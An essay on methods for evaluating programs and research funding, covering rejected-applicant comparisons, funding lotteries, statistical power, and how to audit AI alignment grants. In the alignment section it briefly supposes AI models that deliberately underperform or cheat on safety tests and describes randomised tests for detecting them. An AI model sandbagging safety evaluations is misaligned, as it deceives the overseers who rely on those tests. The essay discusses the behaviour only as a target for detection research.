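Someone other than the program's supporters should write the rival explanations. Weiss observed that evaluators who took a theory-based approach had often designed the program themselves. She saw this as part of a respectable cycle of inventing, testing and revising, but it leaves the person who most expects the program to succeed to imagine how it might have failed. Critics of the World Bank's social funds, by contrast, gave White a detailed account of how the funds might weaken government. A charity that trains welders could ask a competing charity, a local employer or a skeptical economist to write a page on why the trainees would have found work anyway.

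There is little direct evidence on whether outside critics improve these evaluations. Asking people to imagine the opposite result reduced bias in the death penalty experiment, and it is reasonable to expect a real critic to reduce it at least as much. But a critic who knows nothing about the program may think of only the obvious rival explanations, so she should be able to read its files and talk to its staff before writing her critique.

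The evaluator should publish evidence that hurts the program's case as well as evidence that helps it. If she quotes only trainees who praised the course in her contribution story, readers cannot judge how she chose them. She can print the full evidence table, including the number of people who said the course made no difference.

All this takes time. One team in the health review spent seven months on its contribution analysis and thought it should have had eight to ten. Delahais and Toulemonde warned that their thorough approach could cover only a few causal questions per evaluation. An evaluator with a small budget would do better to test the two most doubtful links properly than to collect a few interviews with sympathetic people about all fifteen.

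### Using language models to compare theories

Language models could reduce some of this work. An evaluator can give a model all 100 interview transcripts, the program theory and three rivals, and ask it to find passages that would be more likely under one theory than another. A human analyst might need weeks for this and would usually know which theory the client wanted to confirm. The evaluator can withhold that information from the model by labeling the theories A, B, C and D and removing the charity's name, then repeat the exercise with the theories in a different order to see whether the answers change.

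But the model still relies only on the transcripts, so it will repeat the trainees' mistakes about what the course did for them, and checking its agreement with a human coder won't reveal those mistakes.

A better test would be the one described earlier for human evaluators, with the model judging a program from a trial's program group alone. The trial would have to be unpublished, because the model's training data might otherwise include the results. Companies that sell interview-analysis software have an interest in a good score, so someone else should choose the trials and mark the answers.

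### The World Bank's defense of case studies

Supporters of theory-based evaluation can fairly reply that bad examples don't discredit a method. Experimenters also run trials that are too small or lose half their participants. The Independent Evaluation Group's *The Rigor of Case-Based Causal Analysis* argues that studies of individual cases can support sound causal conclusions. It draws on the group's evaluations of World Bank carbon finance projects, in which the group traced causes within each case and then compared cases.

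The paper attaches strict conditions to this claim. Evaluators need a precise causal theory and must consider alternative explanations diligently. They should choose cases by clear criteria and try to include some where the outcome was bad. Their evidence should be as unique as possible to their proposed explanation, and they should say openly which rival explanations they couldn't rule out. The paper also concedes that case studies can't validly estimate a program's average effect.

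Those conditions and that concession make the disagreement with Cook much smaller. Including bad outcomes is especially valuable. If an evaluator studies ten towns where employment rose after a welding course and finds an energetic instructor in all ten, she may conclude that the instructor was the main reason. If she also studies ten towns where employment didn't rise and finds an energetic instructor in nine of them, she will drop the idea. But this is already a comparison, even if all 20 towns had the course, so selection bias is a risk. The paper warns that testing a theory on a few cases is risky when many factors might explain the outcome.

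The World Bank's newer advice is harder to reconcile with writing down and dating the theory in advance. *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* (Ton, Delahais and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with experienced practitioners, describes good contribution analysis. According to a World Bank post about the guidance, the evaluator moves back and forth between theory, evidence and alternative explanations until the theory has become an "explanation of change", rather than treating her initial theory as a hypothesis to test. Similarly, a World Bank guide to process tracing, which follows the links between a cause and an outcome within one case, tells evaluators to begin by describing what happened.

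This is a sensible way to find an explanation, but the finished theory has the same weakness as a diagram drawn after the results are known. A possible solution is in the guidance, which includes a step for seeking additional evidence after assembling the contribution claims. Before gathering that evidence, an evaluator could save a dated copy of the theory and its rivals, and write down what each one predicts about files she hasn't opened and people she hasn't interviewed.

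3ie, the funder of impact evaluations that White once headed, also rejects the idea that contribution analysis and process tracing are "softer methods". It used them to confirm 146 instances of people using evidence from 81 research projects. Each instance has a stated level of confidence, and an independent jury reviewed them. This is much better than asking researchers whether their work was influential, but readers would also need to know how many proposed instances the jury rejected to judge how strict it was.

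The Independent Evaluation Group acknowledges that evaluators doing case studies often run out of time before they have gone deep enough, and that an organization's internal politics can affect which cases they study, whom they interview and what evidence they may use. Better reasoning won't solve the political problem. If the program's managers pick the cases and can keep an unfavorable memo out of the report, the evaluator may follow every step of the method and still reach the conclusion the managers wanted.

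## Comparison groups in studies of research funding

Studies of research grants can use rejected applicants as a comparison group, even though every project is different, the results may take ten years to appear, and nobody can see how a funded scientist's career would have gone without the money. Most funders turn down more applicants than they accept, so they have a list of people who applied for the same grant and didn't get it. Researchers have used such lists to build comparison groups for medical grants, early-career awards and subsidies to small energy firms.

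Comparing all the winners with all the losers would be a mistake, because reviewers chose the winners for looking better. A study led by Vincent Traag, using data from 14 programs in Europe and North America, gives an idea of the size of the error. RoRI, an institute that studies research funding, describes the study in *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*. Of the people who won early-career funding, 26 percent won a later grant from the same funder, compared with 15 percent of those who lost. Among applicants who only just won or lost, the figures were 20 and 18 percent. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from differences between the people, and the remaining two points could be due to chance.

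### Just above and just below the line

Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers is like comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off in the welding course's entry test. Reviewers score the proposals, and the funder pays for the highest-scoring ones first until the money runs out. Two proposals on either side of the funding line may differ by a fraction of a point, and another reviewer could easily have reversed their order.

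The evaluator first checks that applicants on either side of the funding cutoff had similar records before the competition. She then looks for a sudden jump in later outcomes at the cutoff. A gradual rise across all the ranks would only mean that reviewers can recognize good scientists.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) applied this design to a €250,000 Dutch grant for recent PhD graduates. It compared applicants in the two ranks just above the line with those in the two ranks just below it.

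| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners collected about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, not counting the first award. But papers and citations did not jump at the funding cutoff.

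A theory-based evaluator could easily have misread this program. Her theory might be that a grant gives researchers time to do better research, which then attracts more money. If she followed only the winners, she would see many of them publish well and win again, and would probably report that the theory held. Bol and colleagues found that the grant led to more funding later but not to better research, at least as measured by papers and citations. They suggest that later reviewers treated the first award as a sign of quality, or that winners had more time to write their next proposal.

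Narrow losers were also less likely to apply for a mid-career grant, but this can't be the whole explanation. Among those who did apply, 25 percent of narrow losers won the grant (10 out of 40), compared with 44 percent of narrow winners (26 out of 59).

This design measures the effect of funding on proposals near the line, and the best proposals may benefit more or less than those. The funder must also stick to the line. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a paper on a training program at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), warns that the design doesn't fit many funders because their staff can depart from the reviewers' ranking. If the staff are good at spotting promising people whom the reviewers missed, the applicants left below the line are no longer a fair comparison.

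### Rejected applicants who find other money

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared applicants on either side of the funding cutoff for NIH research grants. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) note in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional paper over the next five years. That was an increase of about 7 percent.

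Jacob and Lefgren estimated the effect of winning this particular grant. That effect is probably smaller than the effect of having research money at all, because rejected applicants often found other funding, not all of which Jacob and Lefgren could observe. The extra paper therefore can't be said to have cost $1.7 million.

A foundation deciding whether to keep a program needs the first number, because the program adds little if its rejected applicants do the same work with other funding. A government deciding how much to spend on science needs the second, because if it cut every grant at once, the researchers who lost them would have no other funder to turn to.

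Stavropoulou and Viney counted how many rejected applicants won similar funding elsewhere, which few studies have done. They studied people who applied for early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. Of the 451 who reached the final stage but did not get an award, 45 (10 percent) had won an early-career award from another funder. The true share may be higher, because Stavropoulou and Viney had no data from the other main British schemes.

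They dropped these 45 people and weighted the remaining losers to resemble the winners in age, publications, earlier funding and other traits. Because the people dropped had impressed another funder, removing them probably weakened the comparison group and made the award look more effective. Even so, the winners overall published no more than the losers and were cited no more, though they brought in more research income. Winners were cited more than losers among women but not among men, but for citations per year, the gap between the women's and men's results is small enough to be due to chance.

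Small companies may find it harder than established scientists to replace a lost grant. Sabrina Howell studied firms that applied to the US Department of Energy for research money, using the department's rankings of them. The rankings used in a later report (Howell, 2019) covered 1995 to 2013. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) estimated that an award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), also reports large gains in patents and revenue. The effects were stronger for firms that were shorter of money, as one would expect if the others could have paid for the work anyway.

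But only the first, smaller grant had these effects. Winners could apply for a larger second grant, which Howell writes in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* had no measurable effect apart from a small gain in patents. Almost 40 percent of the first-round winners never applied for the second grant, and she found signs that weaker firms were more likely to apply. An evaluator who followed only the firms with both grants might have seen patents and sales grow and credited the larger grant with the smaller one's effects.

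### Drawing lots among good proposals

Some funders now choose part of their grants by lottery. Reviewers decide which proposals are good enough, and the funder then draws the winners from those. The winners and losers therefore differ only by chance, as with the 200 applicants for the welding course.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand began choosing the winners of some NZ$150,000 grants at random in 2013. HERC, a health economics center at the University of Oxford, took part in a study of these grants, the first randomized study of whether medical research funding makes researchers more productive. It followed 88 applicants for an average of 3.8 years. The winners published 0.95 times as many papers as the losers (95 percent interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). The researchers rightly call these results inconclusive. The grant could have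 cut the number of papers by a third or raised it by 39 percent, so a study of this size had little chance of detecting a gain of 7 percent like the one at the NIH.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Austria, whose national science fund gives grants of up to about €175,000 for unusually risky ideas. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes how a jury reads anonymous proposals, recommends some for immediate funding and labels others "worthy of funding". The fund's board then selects about as many again from the second group by drawing sealed letters at random. The fund made 107 awards from 1,135 applications between 2020 and 2025.

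Vingre and colleagues conclude that the grants caused researchers to do more novel work, based on a comparison of all funded applicants with unfunded ones before and after the award. That comparison removes fixed differences between the two groups, but the jury may still have picked people who were about to do something new. Comparing lottery winners with lottery losers would avoid this problem, but the evaluators say there were too few of them for precise estimates. If half the awards came from the draw, there have been only about 50 lottery winners in five rounds. Lottery losers can also resubmit the following year, so some of the comparison group may later receive the grant.

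The evaluators also report that grant holders have raised €47.5 million in later funding, compared with the program's cost of €16.3 million, and present this as at least three euros "mobilized" for each euro spent. Nobody has subtracted what these researchers would have raised without the program, though in the Netherlands even the applicants who narrowly missed a grant later won some large ones. The figure also depends on who reports it. In the evaluators' survey, only 12 awardees said they had already secured follow-on funding, totaling €6.2 million.

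Other funders have mostly reported on who wins grants. In April 2025 the British Academy announced in *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* that it would keep its lottery for small grants until 2028. A German foundation held its lottery before peer review instead of after it. According to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025), this raised women's chance of success by almost a quarter.

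These results concern fairness, a common reason for adopting a lottery, but do not show what the money achieved. To learn that, a funder has to follow the unsuccessful applicants for years. HERC's researchers hope to use the British Academy's lottery to do this. The German design would be less suitable because it draws lots before peer review to select who can compete, and reviewers then decide who gets the money.

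### What papers and patents leave out

None of these studies measured whether the research was correct. A flawed paper can receive hundreds of citations, and a careful negative result may receive very few even if it saves other researchers from pursuing an idea that doesn't work. Revenue comes closer to measuring usefulness because somebody paid for the product, but most academic research has no customers.

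An average can also hide the rare success that a funder of risky research cares about most. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that citations varied more among the Austrian projects than among projects with ordinary grants. If a funder expects one project in a hundred to justify the other ninety-nine, an average over 50 projects will probably not include such a project.

Comparing winners with losers also assumes that the grant didn't affect the losers. Suppose a winner develops a new method and publishes it, and a rejected applicant uses it to write a better paper. The grant has helped both of them, but the difference between them shrinks, so the grant looks less valuable than it was. Cohen et al. (2026) report evidence that the energy department's grants encourage complementary innovation at other firms. Howell's comparison would miss any such benefit that her winners and losers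 shared equally.

Competition has the opposite effect. The number of professorships in the Netherlands depends mainly on university budgets. If a narrow winner gets a chair that a narrow loser would otherwise have had, the grant has changed who becomes a professor without adding a professorship. The nine-point gap that Bol and colleagues found could therefore be real for the individuals without benefiting Dutch science as a whole. The same goes for the extra €180,000 if it came out of a fixed budget.

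Comparing whole fields is one way to include the spillovers. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues used quirks in the NIH's rules that gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. They estimated that an extra $10 million led to two to three more patents at drug and biotechnology companies. This method captures benefits to companies that never applied for a grant, but it requires a funder large enough to change the budgets of many fields.

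### Why twenty grants are too few

Small funders have a simpler problem that a lottery alone doesn't solve. Suppose a foundation funds 20 of 40 good proposals, chosen by lottery, and independent judges decide several years later which of the 40 projects succeeded. Assume the true success rate is 50 percent with the grant and 30 percent without it, a larger effect than most of those above.

On average, ten of the funded projects and six of the unfunded ones will succeed. But chance moves both numbers around. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far it typically strays from the true value, is

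√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20) = 0.15, or 15 percentage points

To be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, a difference has to be about twice its standard error, or 30 points. The true difference is only 20 points, so the foundation will find a significant effect only when chance pushes the observed difference to 30 points or more, which happens about a quarter of the time. The other three-quarters of the time, it will find no significant effect, even though the grant raised the success rate by two-thirds.

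In a study of this size, the observed difference has to be at least about 30 points to count as statistically significant, so any such study that detects the benefit will overstate it by roughly half or more.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, the foundation needs about

7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.2² = 90 projects in each group

where 0.2 is the difference in success rates and 7.85 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 80 percent chance of detection. A smaller effect requires many more projects.

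| Projects in each group | Chance of detecting 50% against 30% | Chance of detecting 40% against 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 10% |
| 50 | 55% | 18% |
| 90 | 80% | 29% |
| 350 | Over 99% | 80% |

With about 50 lottery winners and a similar number of losers, an evaluation of Austria's program would have only slightly better than an even chance of detecting the larger effect.

Replacement funding makes the problem worse. Suppose 40 percent of the rejected projects get equivalent money elsewhere and then do as well as the funded ones. The success rate among the rejected projects rises from 30 to 38 percent, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 12. The foundation now needs about 265 projects in each group to detect the gap.

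If it knows which losers found other money, it can recover the original 20 points by dividing the 12-point gap in success by the 60-point gap in funding (12 ÷ 0.6), the same calculation as for the schools that used Comer's practices. But this doesn't reduce the number of projects required.

A foundation that funds 20 projects a year could reach 90 in each group in about five years if it chose all of them by lottery and tracked an equal number that lost. With replacement funding at 40 percent, it would need more than 13 years.

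## Auditing alignment grants that were not randomized

Alignment grants pay for research or training meant to make AI systems act as people intend. Few funders will wait 13 years to learn whether these grants work, and the largest is already preparing for the possibility that very powerful systems will arrive soon. Because the grants were not assigned by lottery, an evaluator who audits them today has to rely on the funder's files, the grantees' papers, and whatever comparisons she can put together afterwards.

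### Who pays, and how they choose

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025, in more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for people seeking or giving money, lists about $400 million from Coefficient, but that total covers more than technical research. It also lists about $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, $35 million from SFF, a fund backed by the donor Jaan Tallinn, and $6 million from Manifund, an online platform. Many of these numbers are guesses from public information.

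The British government's AI Security Institute runs a fund called the Alignment Project, which offers up to £1 million per project. The official call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, offered £15 million in 2025. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic is also a backer, so companies are helping to pay for research that concerns their own systems. Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that the fund received more than 800 applications for its first 60 awards.

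How a funder finds its grantees affects whom an evaluator can later compare them with. The Alignment Project has a list of more than 740 applications it turned down. Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research, although a public request for proposals drove much of its growth in 2025. Manifund lets individual "regrantors" choose grants themselves, sometimes within days. FAR.AI, a research organization that distributes part of a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy, considers only researchers nominated by experts, according to its *Grantmaking* page. When a funder seeks out its grantees, there are no rejected applicants to compare them with, unless someone records who else was considered.

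### What existing reviews have measured

Funders mostly publish how much they spent and which grants went well. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants to individuals and new projects, many of them in AI safety. Its payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, covers 327 grants worth $12.16 million. The fund accepted half of the applications that passed an initial screening. These figures don't measure what the grants achieved.

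In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, an outside reviewer, Sempere (2021), searched for public evidence of what the fund's earlier grantees had done and judged how successful each grant was. He deliberately kept the review quick. Many grantees had little presence online, and he often couldn't tell whether they had produced nothing or had just not posted their work. The review also had no comparison group, so a grant could count as a success even if the grantee would have done the same work without the money.

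In *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, Manifund makes the stronger claim that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program", because a few big successes can justify many failures. Its main example is Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has made.

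That return is impressive if the first grant was necessary. But another funder might have paid the $143,000 to start such a promising group, and a later grant shows only that another funder thought highly of it. In the Netherlands, early grant winners later received more funding than applicants who narrowly missed out, but they did not publish more papers or better-cited ones.

MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni now work full-time in the field. Coefficient Giving cites the figure as evidence that an early grant succeeded. But MATS admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and people able and motivated enough to get in might well have found jobs in AI safety anyway. If 60 percent of the applicants who just missed out also work in the field, the program raised the share by only about 20 percentage points.

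MATS has studied its rejected applicants for another purpose. Its study *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* examines whether applicants' test scores predicted which of them mentors wanted. An evaluator would not need to collect new names to find out what became of the rejected applicants.

### Why funders seldom draw lots

Alignment grants differ too much for most lotteries to be informative. Manifund's grants averaged about $26,000 in 2025, and the Alignment Project's averaged about £450,000. The $160 million grant was larger than Coefficient's total spending on technical AI safety in 2025. No other grant was similar, so a lottery could not have produced a comparison for that one.

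Results can also take years. In 2019, Coefficient first gave $250,000 to what became MATS, which was then a side project by some students. Its first cohort had five fellows. An audit a year or two after the grant would have found very little, but MATS now takes around 100 people at a time.

As with other research grants, teams that lose a funding lottery may benefit from the winners' work, which narrows the difference in outcomes between the two groups. Alignment researchers publish openly, so a losing team can use the winners' software the same week it is released.

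The most serious difficulty is that nobody can measure the final outcome. Unlike funders of a job program, who can count jobs, funders who hope to prevent an AI catastrophe can't count the catastrophes that didn't happen. Even a perfect lottery among a thousand projects would show only whether the funded group wrote more papers or built more tools.

These are good reasons not to expect a randomized trial of alignment funding as a whole, but weaker reasons never to award any grants by lottery. If the Alignment Project's reviewers can't tell whether the last dozen winners are better than the next dozen applicants, the project would lose almost nothing by choosing among those 24 by lottery, and it would have two comparable groups to follow.

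### From the money to extra research

Suppose a foundation gives $200,000 to two researchers who want to detect when an AI model deliberately does badly on a safety test. A year later they publish a method that works, and an AI company starts using it. The foundation wants to say its grant made AI safer. That is true only if the grant led to research that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the research produced the method, the company changed what it did because of the method, and that change lowered risk. An evaluator needs different evidence for each of these steps.

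The main rival explanation for the first link is that somebody else would have paid. The evaluator can call the applicants who narrowly missed a grant and ask whether their projects went ahead anyway. Small funders can do this even though they have too few grants to compare research results, because money has a much larger effect on whether a project takes place than on whether it succeeds. If 95 percent of funded projects go ahead and 50 percent of near-misses do, the number of projects the foundation needs in each group is about

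7.85 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.45² = 12

compared with the 90 it needed to detect a rise in the success rate from 30 to 50 percent. The formula is rough for groups this small, so 20 would be safer, but a foundation could make 20 phone calls in a week.

The near-misses have to resemble the winners, and a similar score doesn't guarantee that they do. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 program. MATS used scores from an automated review to narrow the main research track to about 600 people for mentors to consider, and it made about 120 offers. When MATS paired test-takers whom a mentor had ranked with test-takers whom no mentor had ranked, the ranked person had the higher score in only about 62 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. So mentors were responding to things the score didn't capture. An evaluator who matched fellows with rejected applicants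 on the score alone would leave most of those differences in place.

The cut-off at about 600 offers a cleaner comparison, since passing depended only on the score. But passing led only to a further round, and most people who passed got no offer. If one in ten of those just above the cut-off eventually won a place, the evaluator would have to divide any difference in later careers by 0.1 to estimate the effect of a place, so a chance difference of five points would look like an effect of 50. She would need several years of applicants to get a reasonably precise estimate.

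Other funders' decisions can also help show whether a project depended on the grant. If two other funders had already rejected the same proposal, it probably did. A rejection dated after the award is much weaker evidence, because the other funder may have said no on hearing that the team had its money. There are also fewer independent funders than there seem to be. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient gives to organizations that make grants of their own, and a new fund called Lightcone Commons gets its initial money from Tallinn, the LTFF and Coefficient's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, among others, so three funds may all depend on one donor's opinion.

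### From the research to a finding

The evaluator should check whether a finding is true before asking who deserves credit for it. For the detection method, she can pay somebody to rerun the code on models that the original team didn't use. This check doesn't require a comparison group, and an audit that skips it may credit the grant with a false finding.

If the method works, the main rival explanation is that another team would soon have found it anyway. The best available evidence on this is how often teams in the field make the same discovery independently. The evaluator can take, say, 25 earlier findings and count how often a second team published essentially the same thing within six months, too soon to have started from the first team's paper. If this happened ten times, the rate is roughly 40 percent, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way.

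The count can be too low or too high. It misses teams that drop a project when they see that others have finished it. It also misses research that AI companies never publish, so a finding that looks unique in the journals may already exist inside a company. But it may include teams that quickly copied a result and described it as their own discovery.

Estimating how much sooner a grant produced a finding is more useful than asking only whether the finding would have happened without it. If another team would have found the method eight months later, the grant brought it forward by eight months. That could matter a great deal if a company was about to release a model that cheats on its safety tests, and hardly at all if nobody used the method until the following year. AI tools may be shortening these delays. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and human experts the same eight AI research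 problems and estimated that the best models' efficiency at choosing experiments had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. If that continues, more of the findings that grants pay for would have been made soon afterward without the grants.

### From the finding to adoption

An AI company that uses the detection method may have got it from the paper, or its own staff may have thought of it. To find out, the evaluator needs dated records. If the paper came out in March and the company's code changed in June, that order fits the foundation's theory. But if an engineer described the same method in an internal memo in January, the company had the idea before the paper came out.

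A public citation is weak evidence, since companies lose nothing by citing papers that didn't influence them. It would be far better to find a note from April in which an engineer says the old test missed a problem and proposes trying the one in the paper. Like the shipyard's note about the welder, such a note would be hard to explain if the paper had made no difference. The evaluator will often need the company's permission to see such notes, and the company may show her only the ones it likes.

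New employees can also bring methods to a company. Coefficient Giving believes that MATS alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. An employee who learned the method during a fellowship might introduce it without mentioning any paper, and the adoption records would then not show the grant's influence. The evaluator can find out who first suggested the method by asking the staff, preferably without telling them which funder she is working for.

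### From adoption to lower risk

Nobody can observe how likely a disaster was before the company adopted the method or is now. But part of this link is easier to test than the rest of the causal chain, because researchers can randomize tests even when funders can't randomize grants. They could train some models to do badly on purpose, mix them with ordinary models, and randomly assign each model to the old test or the new one. If the new test catches 70 percent of the models trained to do badly and the old one catches 40 percent, researchers can attribute the difference to the new test, because the old test's rate estimates how many they would have caught without it.

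Inferring lower risk from that result requires theory. Models that researchers trained to cheat may not behave like a model that learned to cheat on its own. Another safeguard at the company might have caught the same models. A company with a better test may also feel safe enough to release a more dangerous system, which would offset some or all of the benefit.

An audit should also look for harm, because alignment research can help companies build more capable systems. *TASTE* introduces a test of how well AI models judge safety research proposals. In the discussion under it, a reader objected that a company could use the test to make its models better at research in general. The author replied that skill on one such test probably doesn't transfer very well to others, but accepted that it might transfer more in future. An evaluator could check for this harm by asking the company whether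 the people who train its most capable models also use the alignment work, and when they started.

The four links allow different wording, depending on what the evaluator has found.

| Link | With only the grantee's files | With good outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Money to extra research | "The grant paid for this work" | "Half of similar projects that we rejected never went ahead" |
| Research to finding | "The team reports a method that works" | "The method worked when others reran it, and no other team published it within a year" |
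| Finding to adoption | "A company uses a similar method" | "The company's notes from April show that it adopted the method because of the paper" |
| Adoption to lower risk | "The method is meant to reduce risk" | "In a randomized test, the method caught more cheating models than the old one" |

Neither column supports the claim "Our grant reduced the risk from AI by 2 percent". A funder may need to guess such a number to choose between grants, but it should present the number as a guess.

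### A worked audit

Suppose the near-misses suggest a 50 percent chance that the two researchers would have found other money and succeeded anyway. Earlier findings suggest a 40 percent chance that, without them, another team would have published the method within a year. If the two are independent, the chance that the method would have been missing without the grant is

(1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3, or 30 percent

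So the field would probably have had the method without the grant, and the foundation can't claim otherwise. It can still truthfully say that its grant was one of the causes, since these researchers used the money to find the method.

Both inputs are uncertain. If the chance of other funding could be from 20 to 80 percent, and the chance of another team's finding the method from 10 to 70 percent, the result ranges from 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent, to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. A funder could defend almost any opinion of the grant by choosing numbers from those ranges.

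Independence is doubtful too, because a fashionable topic attracts both funders and rival teams. Suppose there is an even chance that this topic is fashionable. If it is, the chance of other funding is 80 percent and the chance of another team's finding the method is 70 percent. If it isn't, they are 20 and 10 percent. The averages are still 50 and 40 percent, but the chance that the method would have been missing without the grant is now the average of 6 and 72 percent, which is 39 percent, rather than the 30 percent that independence would give. The grant mattered most if nobody else was interested in the topic, so the evaluator should find out how many other funders and teams were interested when the foundation made its decision.

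More phone calls would narrow the range. If 40 of 80 near-miss projects went ahead without the grant, the chance of other funding is probably between 39 and 61 percent. If the second input is as uncertain as before, the result would range from 12 to 55 percent. That is still wide, but the foundation could reject the idea that the method almost certainly depended on its money.

At 30 percent, the foundation's $200,000 grant works out to about $670,000 for each finding of this kind that would otherwise have been missing. At 72 percent the figure is about $280,000, and at 6 percent about $3.3 million. These figures assume that every such grant produces a finding. If only one in four does, the $670,000 rises to about $2.7 million. An audit of a few chosen successes therefore can't establish the value of a program, even if one success could be worth the cost of all the failures.

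None of this covers adoption. If there was also an even chance that the company would have built an equally good test on its own, and we again assume independence, the chance that the grant changed the company's safeguards is 15 percent.

### How far experts agree about safety research

At several points the evaluator has to rely on someone's opinion of research, such as whether two projects were equally promising or whether a finding was important. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far such opinions agree. An AI model wrote 135 proposals for safety research, based on questions behind real projects. The judges were ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

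Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion. Guessing would match 50 percent of the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
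| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't improve agreement. Agreement rose clearly above chance only when a researcher felt strongly confident afterwards, which was true of fewer than one in five comparisons. To build a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences between proposals at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77 percent of the time. A stricter calculation gives 83 percent but covers only 50 of the pairs.

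The benchmark leaves out closely matched proposals, which are the hardest for a funder to choose between. If experts can barely tell apart proposals near the funding line, chance plays a large part in who gets the money, and near-misses make a better comparison group. The choice still isn't random, because a reviewer who knows an applicant personally may favor her for reasons that also affect how her project turns out.

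The disagreements between researchers rating proposals in *TASTE* are a problem for audits that ask a panel to rate what a grant achieved. Some came from mistakes that more time would fix. In 17 percent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and a commenter calculated that each researcher spent only about ten minutes per proposal. But 23 percent of the disagreements came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21 percent from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. An audit panel would have the same differences when judging finished work, although it would know whether the experiments had succeeded.

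The researchers' agreement doesn't show that they were right, either. Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so the majority may have preferred the worse ones. All ten researchers came from MATS or Constellation, a research center, so they may share assumptions. The field is also small enough that such a panel could easily end up judging its own funders' decisions. Coefficient's chief executive praises MATS in his letter and discloses there that his wife works for it.

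AI models did worse than the researchers on the benchmark. The best of 19, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, and the others scored within the range expected from guessing. Even the 60 percent could be luck, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about that well nearly half the time. But Fable 5 improved from 48 percent when it thought longer, which suggests some skill.

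The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. Another reader pointed out that the researchers could discuss the proposals before giving their final scores, while the models worked alone, and that the researchers had barely beaten chance themselves before discussion. The author agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

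Models do much better when an experiment can settle the matter. In Sherburn's study, the best model chose experiments so well that it matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing. An auditor could reasonably use a model to rerun a grantee's code or to search thousands of papers for an earlier version of a finding. She shouldn't use it to judge how much a finding matters, or leave its work unchecked. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from her own research organization, Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

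### What an audit costs

The LTFF's grants in the payout report averaged about $37,000. If a careful audit of one grant costs $10,000, auditing every grant would cost more than a quarter of the amount granted. The same audit would cost less than 2 percent of an average Alignment Project grant. A fund that makes small grants could audit a random sample of 20, along with 20 applications it narrowly rejected, and learn more than it would from a quick look at all 327 grants.

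A shortage of skilled people may be a bigger problem than a shortage of money. FAR.AI restricts its grants to nominated researchers because it lacks the capacity to evaluate more, and Coefficient describes its grantmakers' time as scarce. Reviewing old grants would leave grantmakers less time for new ones, though a funder that tripled its spending in a year has more reason than most to check its judgment.

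Some grantees won't want an audit. In the payout report by Bergal and colleagues, 52 of the 327 grantees asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. Sempere shared his grant-by-grant judgments only with some of the fund's members. A funder can publish totals without names, but outsiders then can't check the individual judgments.

The greater danger is that audits change what researchers choose to do. If the evaluator credits dated adoption records, teams have a reason to build tools that companies will cite and to avoid theory that might take ten years to matter. This would discourage negative results most. A researcher who shows that a popular safety method doesn't work may save dozens of people from wasting a year on it, but companies rarely record a decision not to use a method. Teams may also spend their time collecting proof of their influence.

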